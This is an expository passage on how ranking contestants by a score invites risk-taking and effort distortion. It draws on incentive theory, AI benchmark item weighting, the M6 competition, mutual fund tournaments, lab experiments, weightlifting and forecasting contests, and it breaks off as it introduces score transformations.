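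An experimenter should check that it can keep the best result before ranking contestants by it. A firm that commissions ten logos can use the best one and discard the others, so it benefits from variety and wants designers to take risks. A firm that hires a vendor because of one very profitable customer can't expect the next customer to be as profitable. An AI provider that picks the best of several variants is in between, because its users benefit from any real advantage the chosen variant has, but not from its luck in the test.

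Even when the firm can keep the best result, a contestant may not try to make that result as good as possible. Suppose a designer's rival is certain to produce a logo worth 11. The designer can produce one worth 12 for certain, or try something original that has a 40% chance of being worth 50 and is otherwise worthless. The original design is worth 20 on average, and the firm could use the rival's logo if the design failed. The designer still chooses the safe logo because it is certain to win.

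## What if the score leaves out part of what the experimenter values?

Most of the tactics so far change the spread or shape of a contestant's results. A contestant can also raise its expected score by moving effort from work the score doesn't measure to work it does.

### Effort follows the weights in the score

Suppose a vendor can do three things for each customer. It can match the customer with a suitable product, provide support after the sale, or pressure the customer into a purchase they will return after the test. The firm values the first two equally and the third not at all, so its weights are f = (1, 1, 0). The firm ranks vendors by purchases during the test, which depend on matching and pressure, so the score's weights are g = (1, 0, 1).

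Let a be the vendor's efforts on the three activities, and let their cost be half the sum of their squares, so each extra unit of an activity costs more than the last. If the vendor gains α for each point of score, it chooses a to maximise $\alpha\,g\cdot a-\tfrac12|a|^2$, where $g\cdot a$ is the sum of the efforts weighted by g. The solution is a = αg = (α, 0, α). The score rises by 2α, but half of that comes from pressure, which is worth nothing, and the vendor provides no support.

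The economist George Baker measured this kind of distortion by the angle θ between f and g, and Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, use the same measure. The angle is defined by

$$\cos\theta=\frac{f\cdot g}{|f|\,|g|}.$$

The value produced, minus the vendor's cost, is $\alpha f\cdot g-\tfrac12\alpha^2|g|^2$. This is largest when $\alpha=f\cdot g/|g|^2$, where it equals $\tfrac12|f|^2\cos^2\theta$. A score with the right weights would yield $\tfrac12|f|^2$, so an incomplete score yields at most a fraction $\cos^2\theta$ of that. In the example, θ is 60°, so the best reward, α = 1/2, yields only a quarter. At α = 1 the vendor's cost equals the value it produces, and at higher α the cost exceeds the value.

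If the vendor dislikes risk, the best reward falls to $f\cdot g/(|g|^2+r\sigma^2)$, where r is the vendor's risk aversion and σ² is the variance of the score. Noise and distortion are therefore separate reasons for weak incentives, and the best reward can be small even when the score has no noise.

### When activities compete for the same time

In this example the vendor never provided support, so a stronger incentive could not reduce it. A firm that didn't care about the vendor's costs would want α as high as possible, since it receives a value of α. The danger to the firm is greater when a contestant has limited time and would have done the unmeasured work anyway.

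Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Teachers can teach basic skills, which tests measure, or higher-order thinking, which in this example they don't. If the teacher is indifferent to risk or the test has no noise, the best reward per point is

$$\alpha=B_1-B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

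Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of a little more effort on the tested and untested work. $C_{12}$ is how much an extra unit of tested work raises the marginal cost of untested work, and $C_{22}$ is how much an extra unit of untested work raises that same cost. If both kinds of work are equally valuable, the reward should be half the value of the tested work when $C_{12}$ is half of $C_{22}$, and zero when they are equal. If the two kinds of work make each other easier, $C_{12}$ is negative and the reward should exceed the value of the tested work.

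In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of home remodelling, a builder divides time between finishing on schedule, which the homeowner can measure, and qualities such as courtesy and attention to detail, which the homeowner can't. The builder is willing to do some work without a bonus, and the job is worthless without the unmeasured part. Any bonus for punctuality would draw all the builder's time to punctuality, so the best contract pays a fixed sum, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. This might explain why such bonuses are rare in home remodelling but common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge another explanation, that homeowners often change the design partway through, which would void any deadline.

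They also suggest splitting the work so that one person does the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another does the rest. A firm could similarly hold a contest only for the part of a campaign that it measures well and pay someone a fixed fee for customer support.

### The same problem in a contest

The firm in the vendor example pays nothing per point of score, but a prize for coming first has a similar effect to paying per point. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) showed that when workers are indifferent to risk, pay based on rank can produce the same efficient effort as pay based on output. If output leaves out something valuable, pay based on rank can distort effort in the same way as pay based on output.

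Suppose two identical vendors compete for a prize worth R, with k customers each, and each customer's measured outcome has standard deviation σ. In a symmetric equilibrium the vendors choose the same efforts. By the normal formula for the sample mean, an extra point of expected score then raises a vendor's chance of winning by $\sqrt{k}/(2\sigma\sqrt\pi)$. Multiplying by the prize gives the value of a point:

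$$\alpha=\frac{R\sqrt{k}}{2\sigma\sqrt{\pi}}.$$

Each vendor again chooses a = αg. This equilibrium exists only if the noise is large enough relative to the prize. Otherwise a vendor would do better by giving up or by overtaking its rival.

Vendors work harder when the prize is larger or the score is less noisy. A larger test reduces the noise, so it strengthens their incentive to work on whatever the score counts. If the score leaves out something the experimenter values, a larger test can therefore make the vendors' behaviour worse.

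Suppose each vendor also cares about its true performance, f·a, as much as the firm does, and has two units of effort to divide among the three activities. Without a contest, it would choose (1, 1, 0). The table shows how it divides its effort in a contest when σ = 20 and the prize is worth about 3.5.

| Customers per vendor | Matching | Support | Pressure | Expected score | True performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
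| No contest | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 1.33 | 1.83 |
| 400 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 900 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

As the test grows, the score doubles while true performance falls by a quarter. If the firm quadrupled the number of customers, it would have to halve the prize, for example by offering a shorter contract, to keep the vendors' behaviour unchanged.

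The firm may control only part of the prize. Kaarbøe and Olsen point out that teachers may teach to the test even if nobody pays them for scores, because good results suggest talent and may lead to a higher salary later. A vendor that wins a well-known contest can also use the result to attract other clients. A more precise test may increase this reputational prize, because winning it is stronger evidence of quality.

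### Weighting the items of an AI benchmark

An experimenter can change the score's weights instead of weakening the incentive. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice for AI benchmarks, which are sets of test questions, or items. Most benchmarks report the plain average, which gives every item the same weight.

In their main model, a single lab chooses how much to invest in various kinds of training, and a designer chooses the weights v to maximise the social value of the improvements minus the costs of effort and risk. The best weights are

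$$v^{*}=(M+r\Sigma)^{-1}Mw,$$

where w lists the social value of improving each item, M records how readily effort improves them, Σ is the covariance of the noise, and r is the lab's aversion to risk. For a single item with improvability x and noise variance s, this becomes $v^*=xw/(x+rs)$. An item should therefore get more weight if improving it is valuable, if labs can improve it cheaply, and if its results are reliable. Noise matters because a risk-averse lab is reluctant to invest in an improvement that may not show up in the score.

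Haupt and colleagues estimated these three properties for items from several standard multiple-choice tests. To estimate social value, they used a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they wanted AI to automate or assist with, and had an AI model match test items to types of work. Only 6% of the matches, weighted by relevance, were to work where people welcomed both automation and assistance, while over a quarter were to work where people wanted little or no AI involvement. For each of the 52 mathematics items in a sample of 317, at least one general-knowledge item was better overall on these two measures.

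For half of the items, fine-tuning the model on example answers was the cheapest way to improve results, at a median cost of about $8,500. The median was $250,000 for items that responded best to more pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. A plain average therefore encourages labs to work on the cheaper items. HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test whose wrong answers are designed to fool AI models, had about three times as much noise as the general-knowledge test MMLU after adjusting for difficulty.

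Haupt and colleagues did not calculate a final set of weights, and these estimates are more a guide to what a designer should check than weights to adopt. The workers' wishes don't cover what consumers, students and scientists want, and the models were far smaller than leading ones. The fine-tuning examples were all mathematical, so the estimates of difficulty may be a poor guide to how easily a lab could improve other items with suitable examples.

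The formula also counts every increase in an item's score as a real improvement. If a lab can easily raise its score on an item by training on leaked answers, the item will look highly improvable and receive more weight, unless the designer lowers the social value assigned to it. To make that adjustment in the vendor example, the designer would have to know how much of the rise in purchases came from pressure.

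In an appendix, Haupt and colleagues let two identical labs compete for a prize. Multiplying all the weights by ten now changes nothing, because it doesn't affect which lab is ahead. The designer therefore controls only the relative weights, and the prize determines the strength of the incentive. The formula for the weights has the same form as before, with two changes. A number that depends on the prize replaces r, and the value of each item is halved because both labs expend effort but society uses only the winner's model.

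This number can be negative, in which case noisier items should get more weight. Suppose two items are equally valuable and equally improvable, but the noise in one has twice the standard deviation of the noise in the other. At one particular prize, both should have the same weight. If the prize is half as large, the noisier item should get about 56% as much weight as the other. If it is twice as large, the noisier item should get about 1.9 times as much, because the labs are already working too hard and noise weakens their incentive. But the labs in this model are equally good, so it doesn't matter which one the experimenter chooses. For an experimenter who needs to find the better lab, the extra noise would make the ranking less reliable.

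### When everyone works harder and the ranking stays the same

If all contestants distort their effort in the same way, the best one may still win. *Strategic ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2022) models applicants to a school that admits a fixed share of them by rank. An applicant's score is their skill multiplied by a function of their effort. In every equilibrium, almost all applicants have the same chance of admission as they would if the school ranked them by skill alone.

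A more skilled applicant can reach any given score with less effort. If a score is worth reaching for one applicant, it is also worth reaching for anyone more skilled, so nobody ends up with a higher chance of admission than a more skilled applicant.

The effort can still use up much of what admission is worth. In one of their examples, skill is spread evenly from 0 to 2, the score is skill times the square root of effort, and the cost is effort squared, with admission worth 1. If the school admits the top 20%, their model implies that the cost of effort equals the full value of admission for the weakest admitted applicant and averages 65% of it across all admitted applicants. The rejected applicants make no effort. All the admitted applicants have the same score, so the school admits the most skilled applicants but can't tell which of them is best.

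This result depends on several assumptions: there is one skill, effort is equally hard for everyone and brings everyone the same return, scores contain no noise, and there are so many applicants that no individual affects the competition. With only a few contestants and no noise, contestants may choose their effort at random, as in the winner-take-all contests without gambling, so a weaker one can sometimes win.

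A similar result holds on average in the noisy contest between two vendors. Suppose the vendors have the same costs, but one's quality gives it a fixed head start in both score and true performance. An extra point of score adds as much to the leader's chance of winning as to its rival's, so both put in the same extra effort and the expected gap between them stays the same.

If one vendor is better at gaming the score, gaming changes the gap between the vendors' expected scores. Suppose the better vendor has a head start of 0.3 points, but its rival can pressure customers at half the cost and so uses twice as much pressure. With σ = 20, a prize worth about 1.8, and no limit on total effort, the better vendor wins 51% of the time with 100 customers and 45% with 400. If neither vendor made any extra effort, the better vendor would win 54% of the time with 100 customers and 58% with 400. The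 larger test makes the firm more likely to choose the wrong vendor because it increases the reward for pressure, which favors the rival.

Liu and colleagues study a version in which some applicants have better resources, which multiply the score they get from a given amount of skill and effort. If the multiplier is 1.2 for one group and 1 for the other, an applicant from the first group with a skill of 85 ranks above one from the second with a skill of 100. The equilibrium preserves the ranking by skill multiplied by resources, rather than by skill alone.

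Having several skills can also change how applicants rank. Suppose the score weights two skills equally, effort on either is equally hard, and its returns don't diminish. Each applicant then puts all their effort where it raises their score most. An applicant with skills of 10 and 2 outranks one with skills of 7 and 7, although the second has the higher average.

Liu and colleagues find that when the school can't measure one valuable skill, such as creativity, it may do better by making admission partly random. In this version, applicants have a fixed amount of effort and willingly spend on creativity whatever they don't spend on the test. The school could admit half of the top 40% by lottery instead of admitting everyone in the top 20%. Reaching the cutoff is then worth half as much, so applicants put less effort into the test and more into creativity. How random admission should be depends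 on how much the school values the unmeasured skill.

### What stops a measure from getting worse

Contests often repeat, and contestants copy whatever worked last time. Braganza (2019) simulates this in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, using a proxy, a measure that stands in for a social goal. As in Baker's work, an angle represents the gap between proxy and goal, usually 45°. Each of 100 agents has a practice that points somewhere between the proxy and goal directions, and chooses how much effort to put into it. Agents want to rank above a cutoff on the proxy but also care about the goal. In each round, each agent below the cutoff has a 10% chance of being replaced by a new agent, who copies a successful agent's practice with small random changes.

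Over 10,000 rounds, practices moved towards the proxy but settled before they served it alone. Where they settled depended mainly on the angle between proxy and goal and on how much agents cared about the goal. More intense competition, in which a larger share of agents fell below the cutoff, made practices settle sooner but hardly changed where they settled. An earlier model, in which agents didn't care about the goal, had predicted a decline to the worst possible practices. Caring about the goal limited the decline about twice as effectively when Braganza let agents choose their practices directly.

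This is consistent with the vendor example, where a stronger incentive to win made the distortion worse, because Braganza varied the share of losers, not the value of winning. A more valuable prize would make concern for the goal relatively weaker, and in the simulations weaker concern led to worse practices. The simulations show that concern for the goal can limit the decline, but they don't measure how strong it is among real contestants.

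An employer could also select people who have this concern. Chaigneau (2026), in *Misaligned agents*, argues that firms should hire managers who care more than the firm itself does about work that is hard to measure. The firm can then strongly reward measurable work without leading the manager to neglect the rest. A contest that ranks only by the measure may select against such people. In Braganza's simulations, intense competition discouraged even talented agents whose practices served the goal, because they could no longer keep up on the proxy.

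## Do real contestants play for rank instead of performance?

The models so far show what contestants could gain by playing for rank. Establishing that they do so is harder, because experimenters usually see only their results. The M6 contest is an exception because its organisers also recorded every team's holdings.

### The M6 contest

M6 was the sixth in a series of forecasting competitions run by Spyros Makridakis and colleagues. It lasted a year, ending in February 2023, and offered $300,000 in prizes. Teams of up to five people could enter a forecasting challenge, an investment challenge, or a "duathlon" that combined the two. One aim was to see how far good forecasts lead to good investments. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2025) found only a limited connection between teams' forecasts and their investments.

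The investment challenge used 100 assets: 50 large American stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like a single stock. Before each of twelve four-week periods, teams submitted a portfolio. They could hold an asset long, which pays off if its price rises, or short, which pays off if its price falls. The positions, ignoring their direction, had to add up to between 25% and 100% of the team's capital. The organisers ranked the 163 teams that completed all twelve periods by

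$$IR=\frac{\sum_t r_t}{s},$$

where $r_t$ is the portfolio's log return on day t and s is the standard deviation of those daily returns. Dividing this ratio by about 15 gives roughly the usual annual Sharpe ratio with a safe rate of zero. The top five teams over the year won prizes, as did the top three in each quarter.

The organisers knew that a year was short for this purpose. The International Institute of Forecasters' *Announcing the M6 Forecasting Competition* (2022) warned that the awards could not properly account for rare, extreme market returns.

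### Being unlike the rivals

As with the Sharpe ratio, taking larger positions does not help. But a team's chance of overtaking a rival also depends on how closely the two teams' scores move together.

Suppose two teams expect equal scores for the rest of the contest. Each score has standard deviation σ, and the correlation between them is ρ. The difference between the scores then has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, so if returns are normal, a team that trails by g overtakes the other with probability

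$$\Phi\left(\frac{-g}{\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right).$$

The trailing team wants a low or negative correlation between its results and the leader's. The leader wants a high correlation, and can't lose if it copies its only rival exactly.

Suppose a team trails by 10 points with three periods, or about 60 trading days, left. The ratio measures returns in units of their daily standard deviation, so σ is about $\sqrt{60}\approx 7.7$. The trailing team has a 2% chance of catching up if its portfolio's correlation with the leader's is 0.8, and a 25% chance if the correlation is −0.8.

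Staněk (2024), in *M6 Investment Challenge*, worked out how a team could separate its results from the rest of the field's by holding more short positions. Most M6 teams held mainly long positions, so their results tended to rise and fall with the market.

Staněk built a simple model of the contest in which nobody could predict returns and 162 teams picked positions at random, with slightly more longs than shorts. He then added one team that wanted to finish first. Working backwards from the last period, he calculated the share of long positions that would give this team the best chance of winning, given the time left and its distance from the best rival.

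The team should start with mostly short positions. If these put it in or near the lead, it should switch to mostly long positions to copy the field and protect its rank. If it is unlikely to catch a rival because the gap is too large or the end too near, it should go short again. M6 teams could have devised such a strategy at the time, because the public leaderboard after the first period was enough to show that the field leaned towards long positions.

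### What playing for rank was worth

The table compares this strategy with three others in Staněk's simulations.

| Strategy | Expected ratio | First place | Top five | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random positions, like the rest of the field | 2.96 | 0.6% | 3.1% | 12.3% |
| Equal long positions in all 100 assets | 6.37 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 7.9% |
| Best portfolio for a team with some ability to predict returns | 11.76 | 1.5% | 7.6% | 26.9% |
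| Playing for first place | −6.78 | 1.9% | 6.3% | 12.6% |

The team playing for first place won three times as often as a typical team, although its expected return was negative. It won slightly more often than a skilled team whose expected ratio was almost double the market's, but it also finished near the bottom unusually often.

The natural action for a team that cannot predict returns is to hold every asset long, which gives it the best expected ratio. This is also the worst of the four strategies for winning a prize, because a portfolio that resembles the market rarely finishes far from the middle. Playing for first place instead raised the chance of winning from about 0.1% to 1.9%.

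The advantage was much smaller for less extreme goals. A team that aimed for the top 20 got there 14.4% of the time, compared with 12.3% for a typical team.

Staněk also tested the strategy with real data, by resampling the contest's market returns and the teams' submitted portfolios. A team playing for first place now won 5.9% of the time, against 0.6% for a typical team. He attributes the larger advantage to poor market returns that year. Another likely reason is that about 75% of real positions were long, compared with 54% in the simulated field, so a team with many short positions stood out more.

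The 5.9% figure does not isolate the benefit of playing for rank, however, because the strategy also performed better on average in the resampled data. Staněk writes that it had a worse expected ratio than its rivals in both tests, but in that data it averaged −1.44, better than the −2.51 average for typical portfolios. The simulated result of 1.9% is better evidence that a contestant can improve its chances while worsening its expected performance.

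### What the M6 teams did

The real rankings matched the pattern Staněk's model predicts. Teams with relatively few long positions were over-represented at both the top and the bottom. Teams with an above-median share of long positions took only one of the 25 top-five places (five for each quarter and five for the whole year). Over the whole year, 10.8% of the teams below the median reached the top ten, compared with 1.3% of the others.

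The median share of long positions was at least 80%, so a team "below the median" could still have been mostly long. The other half included more than a dozen teams that held the organisers' benchmark, with equal long positions in everything, and so had little chance of a prize. The 25 places are also not independent, since a team that did well in one quarter was more likely to do well over the year.

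Schneider, Rankin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking M6 Competitors*, show how much the mix of long and short positions matters even when nobody has a strategy. They generated 1,000 random portfolios of each of several kinds, choosing ten assets afresh for each period. Portfolios with only long positions had an average correlation of 0.87 with one another, and none matched the contest winners' Sharpe ratios of more than 2. When the direction of each position was also random, the average correlation fell to 0.14 and the range of Sharpe ratios was wider than among the real teams. For comparison, the average correlation among real teams was 0.41. (All three figures ignore the sign of the correlation.)

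A team's short positions may therefore have taken it to the top even if it didn't hold them for that purpose. The S&P 500 lost more than 4% during the contest, and a team that expected this would have gone short for ordinary investment reasons. Staněk acknowledges that his analysis shows only that teams could have benefited from playing for rank, not that they deliberately did so. He compared each team's average share of long positions with its rank, but did not test whether teams changed that share when their rank changed.

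A few contestants described their motives. Miguel Perez Michaus, who came a close second in the duathlon, wrote, "I mainly used risk expansion/contraction to maximize my chances for the duathlon prize". Staněk says descriptions by other leading teams also suggest that many thought about the contest strategically. This is direct evidence of intent, but it comes from teams that did well and chose to explain how.

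### Was there any skill to find?

Staněk also tested whether every team could have had the same expected ratio. The standard test is unreliable with so many teams and only one year of data. In his simulations with 163 equally good teams, it wrongly indicated differences every time. To correct this, he randomly reversed the direction of each team's whole portfolio in each period, which gives every team an expected ratio of zero, and used the results to set the threshold. The corrected test gave a p-value of 0.926, so the spread of scores was no larger than chance would often produce.

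The teams may still have differed in skill, because one year is too short to detect moderate differences. In the simulations, the skilled team's expected ratio was nearly twice the market's, but it still missed the top ten 85% of the time.

Schneider and colleagues seemingly found the opposite. They estimated each team's alpha, the return left after accounting for its exposure to market indices, and a joint test rejected the hypothesis that every alpha was zero (p < 0.0001). But that test requires inverting a covariance matrix, which is impossible if some teams have identical returns, as 15 did. Unless the researchers removed the duplicates, the result is hard to interpret. The individual estimates show little sign of skill. With seven indices, 12 of the 163 alphas were significant at the 5% level, compared with about eight expected by chance, and 11 of those 12 were negative.

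### Mutual funds at mid-year

Mutual funds compete over longer periods and for larger prizes. Investors move money into funds that did well in the previous calendar year, and managers earn fees on the money they manage. In *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024) found that new money increased the size of the top 5% of funds by nearly 12% over the following year, and that inflows rose most steeply within the top fifth. A fund behind at mid-year may therefore gain more from a lucky second half than it would lose from an unlucky one.

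Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, looked for this behaviour in 334 growth-oriented funds between 1976 and 1991. Funds that were losing at mid-year tended to raise their volatility more in the second half than funds that were winning. The effect grew stronger as the industry expanded and investors paid more attention to performance.

Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, repeated the analysis with daily returns, and the effect disappeared. Daily data give a much more precise estimate of volatility because half a year contains about 125 daily returns but only six monthly ones. Busse traced the earlier finding to a bias in the monthly estimates caused by correlation between returns on nearby days.

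Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, identified a different bias. Sorting funds by their results in the first half of the year also sorts them by the risk they took. If the market rises, for example, the riskier funds tend to be the winners. Unusually high risk tends to return to normal later, so the winners appear to become cautious even if no manager reacted to the ranking. After correcting for this, Schwarz still found that losing funds increased their risk.

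A fund's volatility can also change because the stocks it already owns become more volatile. Karoui and Meier (2015), in *Fund performance and subsequent risk*, used data on funds' holdings to separate these changes from the ones managers made by trading, and found only weak evidence of tournament behaviour.

Chen and colleagues argue that researchers have been watching the trailing funds when they should have been watching the leader. In their model, several equally able funds compete for one prize, and taking risk costs nothing. Every fund starts at maximum risk, so those that fall behind cannot add more. Only the leader lowers its risk, and only if its lead is large enough. With many rivals, one of them will probably get lucky, so a small lead is not worth protecting.

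They tested this with daily returns for American equity funds from 1999 to 2022, which gave 58,419 yearly records. They compared each fund's annualised volatility in the first and second halves of the year. Relative to funds in the middle, the top fifth at mid-year cut volatility by 0.42 percentage points and the bottom fifth cut it by 0.34 points. Both changes are small compared with the average volatility of 20%, and the difference between winners and losers is only 0.08 points.

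The size of the lead had a clearer effect. Each additional percentage point of lead went with a further cut of 0.63 points. Most leads were small. The median leading fund was 1.5 points above the cutoff for the top fifth, and 95% of leading funds were within about 3.4 points of it. A fund 3.4 points above the cutoff would be expected to cut only about 1.1 points more than the median leader. Chen and colleagues give the example of a 10-point lead, which implies a cut of more than 6 points, but very few funds are that far ahead. The average leader's cut roughly doubled in December alone, as expected if funds protect a lead more towards the end of the year.

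The sorting bias could explain part of this, because funds with the most extreme results probably took unusual risks in the first half. It would also explain why losing funds cut risk, which the model does not predict. Chen and colleagues reply that distance from the middle had a noticeably weaker effect on losing funds than on leading ones, so at least some of the difference reflects deliberate choice. They suggest that losing managers may become cautious because they fear being fired. A contestant in a winner-take-all contest has nothing comparable to lose by finishing last.

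Even the expected direction of the effect is in dispute. *Difference in Interim Performance and Risk Taking with Short-Sale Constraints* presents a model in which managers face limits on short selling and mid-year winners choose more volatile portfolios than losers. Observing this pattern therefore doesn't show that managers ignore the ranking. But a theory that fits either pattern is difficult to test with fund returns alone.

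Researchers have not settled whether mutual funds play for rank instead of performance. A paper summarised by Knowledge at Wharton refers to "ample evidence" that lagging funds take more risk, and argues that these funds push up the prices of risky stocks. But Boumda, Duxbury and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual fund tournaments*, found that funds that improved their rank in the second half were more likely to attract money efficiently, but found no direct link between that reward and changes in market exposure, concentration or the share held in stocks.

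Comparing different contracts may be more informative than comparing winners with losers. Many fund companies hire outside advisers, whose contracts reward success more strongly than they punish failure. *The Risk of Outsourcing* (Lee, Patel and Venkatesan, 2026) reports causal evidence that these incentives make the conditional portfolio choices of outsourced funds about twice as risky as those of funds managed in-house, and that the extra risk worsens performance. The effect was weaker when the company used the adviser's name to market the fund or hired a nearby adviser. This suggests that reputation and supervision can restrain gambling, although the study concerns incentive contracts more than rank.

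### Laboratory experiments

In a laboratory, the experimenter can set the prizes, the available risks and what each contestant knows about the others. Nieken and Sliwka varied the correlation between two contestants' gambles. When the gambles were independent, leaders were more likely to play safe, while trailing contestants almost always took the risk. When the gambles were correlated, leaders often took the risk too.

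The formula for the trailing M6 team explains why. Suppose a leader is 1 point ahead, and its rival takes a normally distributed gamble with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The leader wins 69% of the time if it plays safe, but only 64% if it takes an independent gamble with the same distribution. If its gamble has a correlation of 0.9 with its rival's, it wins 87% of the time. With normal gambles of equal spread, the leader should gamble rather than play safe whenever the correlation is above one half. An observer who looked only at how much risk each contestant took would think this leader reckless.

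Dijk, Holmén and Kirchler (2014), in *Rank matters*, tested whether people need a prize to behave this way. They ran 18 sessions with ten subjects in each. Subjects started with 15,000 tokens and chose 100 shares in each of twelve periods. Every share had an expected payoff of zero, but there were three kinds:

- A long shot lost 15 tokens with probability 5/6 and gained 75 with probability 1/6.
- A steady earner gained 15 tokens with probability 5/6 and lost 75 with probability 1/6.
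- An even bet gained or lost 20 tokens with equal probability.

Each kind came in two versions. In one, a single die roll determined the payoff for everyone in the session. In the other, each subject had a separate roll.

Subjects who are far behind need long shots to catch up. With one period left, someone who is 5,000 tokens behind could gain up to 7,500 by buying only long shots, but at most 2,000 from even bets and 1,500 from steady earners. A leader has reason to buy steady earners instead, because they will probably extend the lead slightly.

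The researchers divided the sessions into three groups. Some subjects earned money in proportion to their tokens and saw only their own results. Others were paid the same way but also saw their rank. The rest were paid entirely by rank. Subjects who saw their rank behaved as the theory predicts: those near the bottom preferred long shots, and those near the top preferred steady earners. The pattern was almost the same whether or not rank affected their pay, and it was absent when subjects did not know their rank.

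If this holds more widely, an experimenter can't prevent gaming just by making the prize smaller. Publishing a leaderboard may be enough to cause it. This also makes the M6 evidence harder to interpret, because a team with no realistic hope of a prize may still have wanted to move up the leaderboard.

Finance professionals may care more about rank itself than students do. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, ran similar experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Professionals who were behind took more risk when they saw a ranking, even if it did not affect their pay, while students did so only when money depended on rank. The student result conflicts with Dijk and colleagues' experiment, so the effect of rank alone may depend on who is competing and how. According to *Social motives and risk-taking in investment decisions*,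 the professionals saw their rankings privately and anonymously, so they were not trying to impress anyone else.

Other experiments have found similar behaviour. In *Winners and losers in investment competition* (2024), subjects increased their portfolio risk after falling in the ranking and reduced it after rising, whatever their current rank. *Risk-taking in tournaments* (Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann, 2016) found that subjects took more risk when a smaller proportion of them could win. This fits the M6 simulations, in which playing for rank improved the chances of finishing first much more than the chances of finishing in the top 20.

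### Weightlifting

In most sports, as in investment contests, spectators see the result but not the risk the athlete meant to take. Weightlifting is an exception because lifters must announce the weight they will attempt. A heavier weight would improve the result more but is harder to lift, so the announcement shows how much risk the lifter has chosen before luck affects the result.

*Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) used these announcements to study professional weightlifting competitions. Lifters just behind the leaders took the most risk, while the leaders and those far behind took less. Lifters close to the top also failed more often than their chosen weights would explain, although they had the most to gain from success.

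Lifters far behind don't take risks as they would in the simple two-contestant model, in which the weaker side always wants more variance. One explanation is that a lifter in tenth place has little to gain from gambling, because no weight they could plausibly lift would win a medal. The fall in success near the top is a separate problem for an experimenter. If pressure makes leaders perform worse, showing contestants the interim ranking can distort the result even if nobody changes strategy.

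### Forecasting contests

A forecaster can take risks by reporting probabilities more extreme than their real beliefs. *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, a 2020 essay, gives the example of a contest to predict Joe Biden's margin of victory or defeat in Georgia, with a prize only for first place. A close result might have been the most likely, but most forecasters would have predicted one, so someone who put more weight on a large margin would have had fewer rivals to beat if it happened.

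A commenter replying for the forecasting website Metaculus suggested that with more than 20 questions, the chance of winning with extreme forecasts would probably be vanishingly small. To see how far this holds, suppose 100 forecasters answer questions about independent events, each with a 70% chance of happening. Each forecaster's score is the average squared difference between forecast and result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The lowest score wins. If everyone reports 70%, they tie, and each has a 1% chance of winning a random tie-break.

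A forecaster who instead reports 100% for every event will win if more than 85% of the events happen. The probability of this is 15% with ten questions, 3.5% with 20 and 0.7% with 50, so 20 questions are not quite enough in this example. But a forecaster who reports 80% on one question and 70% on the rest wins whenever that event happens, which is 70% of the time however many questions there are. Real forecasters disagree with one another, so such a small change would gain much less in practice. Still, adding questions discourages large exaggerations more than small ones.

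The evidence that forecasters play for rank instead of performance is mostly anecdotal, and the clearest case from M6 involves a leader avoiding risk. In the forecasting challenge, teams gave the probability that each asset's return would rank in each fifth of the assets, and lower scores were better. Shrish, who won the last quarter, submitted a baseline forecast for the final month to limit that month's score to 0.16.

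A team scores 0.16 if it gives every asset a 20% probability of finishing in each fifth of the ranking. Because each fifth always contains exactly 20 of the 100 assets, the score is the same whatever the market does. Shrish's average for the quarter was 0.1537, which implies about 0.1505 for the first two months and 0.16 for the third. The contestant gave up the chance to improve on 0.16 in order to remove the risk of a bad month, judging from earlier quarters that the resulting average had a good chance of winning. Shrish won, although the last forecast contained no information about which assets would do well.

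### Telling gaming from luck

An unusual final score is weak evidence of gaming, and so is a disappointing performance afterwards, since luck can produce both. Schneider and colleagues calculated that an investor who moved their money each month into the ten M6 teams with the best returns in the previous month would have lost about 13%, while one who chose the ten worst teams would have gained about 7%. This suggests that a good month was a poor guide to skill, but it doesn't show why the teams took their risks.

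Better evidence comes from what contestants choose after learning their rank. In Dijk and colleagues' experiment, dice determined the payoffs, so a subject's rank did not reflect skill at predicting them. Subjects who saw no ranking had the same gains and losses but did not adjust their risk in the same way, a comparison that fund studies lack. But people may behave differently when their careers depend on the result. The weightlifting study covers contests with real prizes and records risk separately from success, but lifters near the top may differ from the others in temperament as well as rank.

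Researchers could apply a similar test to M6, whose records include every portfolio and interim ranking. If teams were playing for rank, those that fell behind should have made their portfolios less like the leaders', and those that moved ahead should have made theirs more like their rivals'. A team that simply expected the market to fall would have had no reason to change its positions when its rank changed. The test would work best on pairs of teams with similar portfolios, one of which narrowly moved ahead of the other.

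The same data would help the firm that compares two advertising vendors. If it records each vendor's campaigns and when the vendor saw interim results, it can check whether the vendor took more risk after falling behind.

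## Can a transformation of the score make honest play the best choice?

Records of a vendor's campaigns may help a firm detect gaming after the test. Toulis and colleagues try to prevent it by choosing a score under which the natural action gives each vendor its best chance of winning. They apply a mathematical function to an ordinary estimate, such as the sample mean, and argue that with the right function, contestants no longer gain by changing how much risk they take.

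### From an estimate to a score

The experimenter first needs an estimate of each contestant's true performance. Toulis and colleagues call $T_i$ an identifying statistic if, for any fixed actions,

$$\sqrt{k}\,\bigl(T_i-\chi(A_i)\bigr)\to N(0,\sigma_i^2)$$

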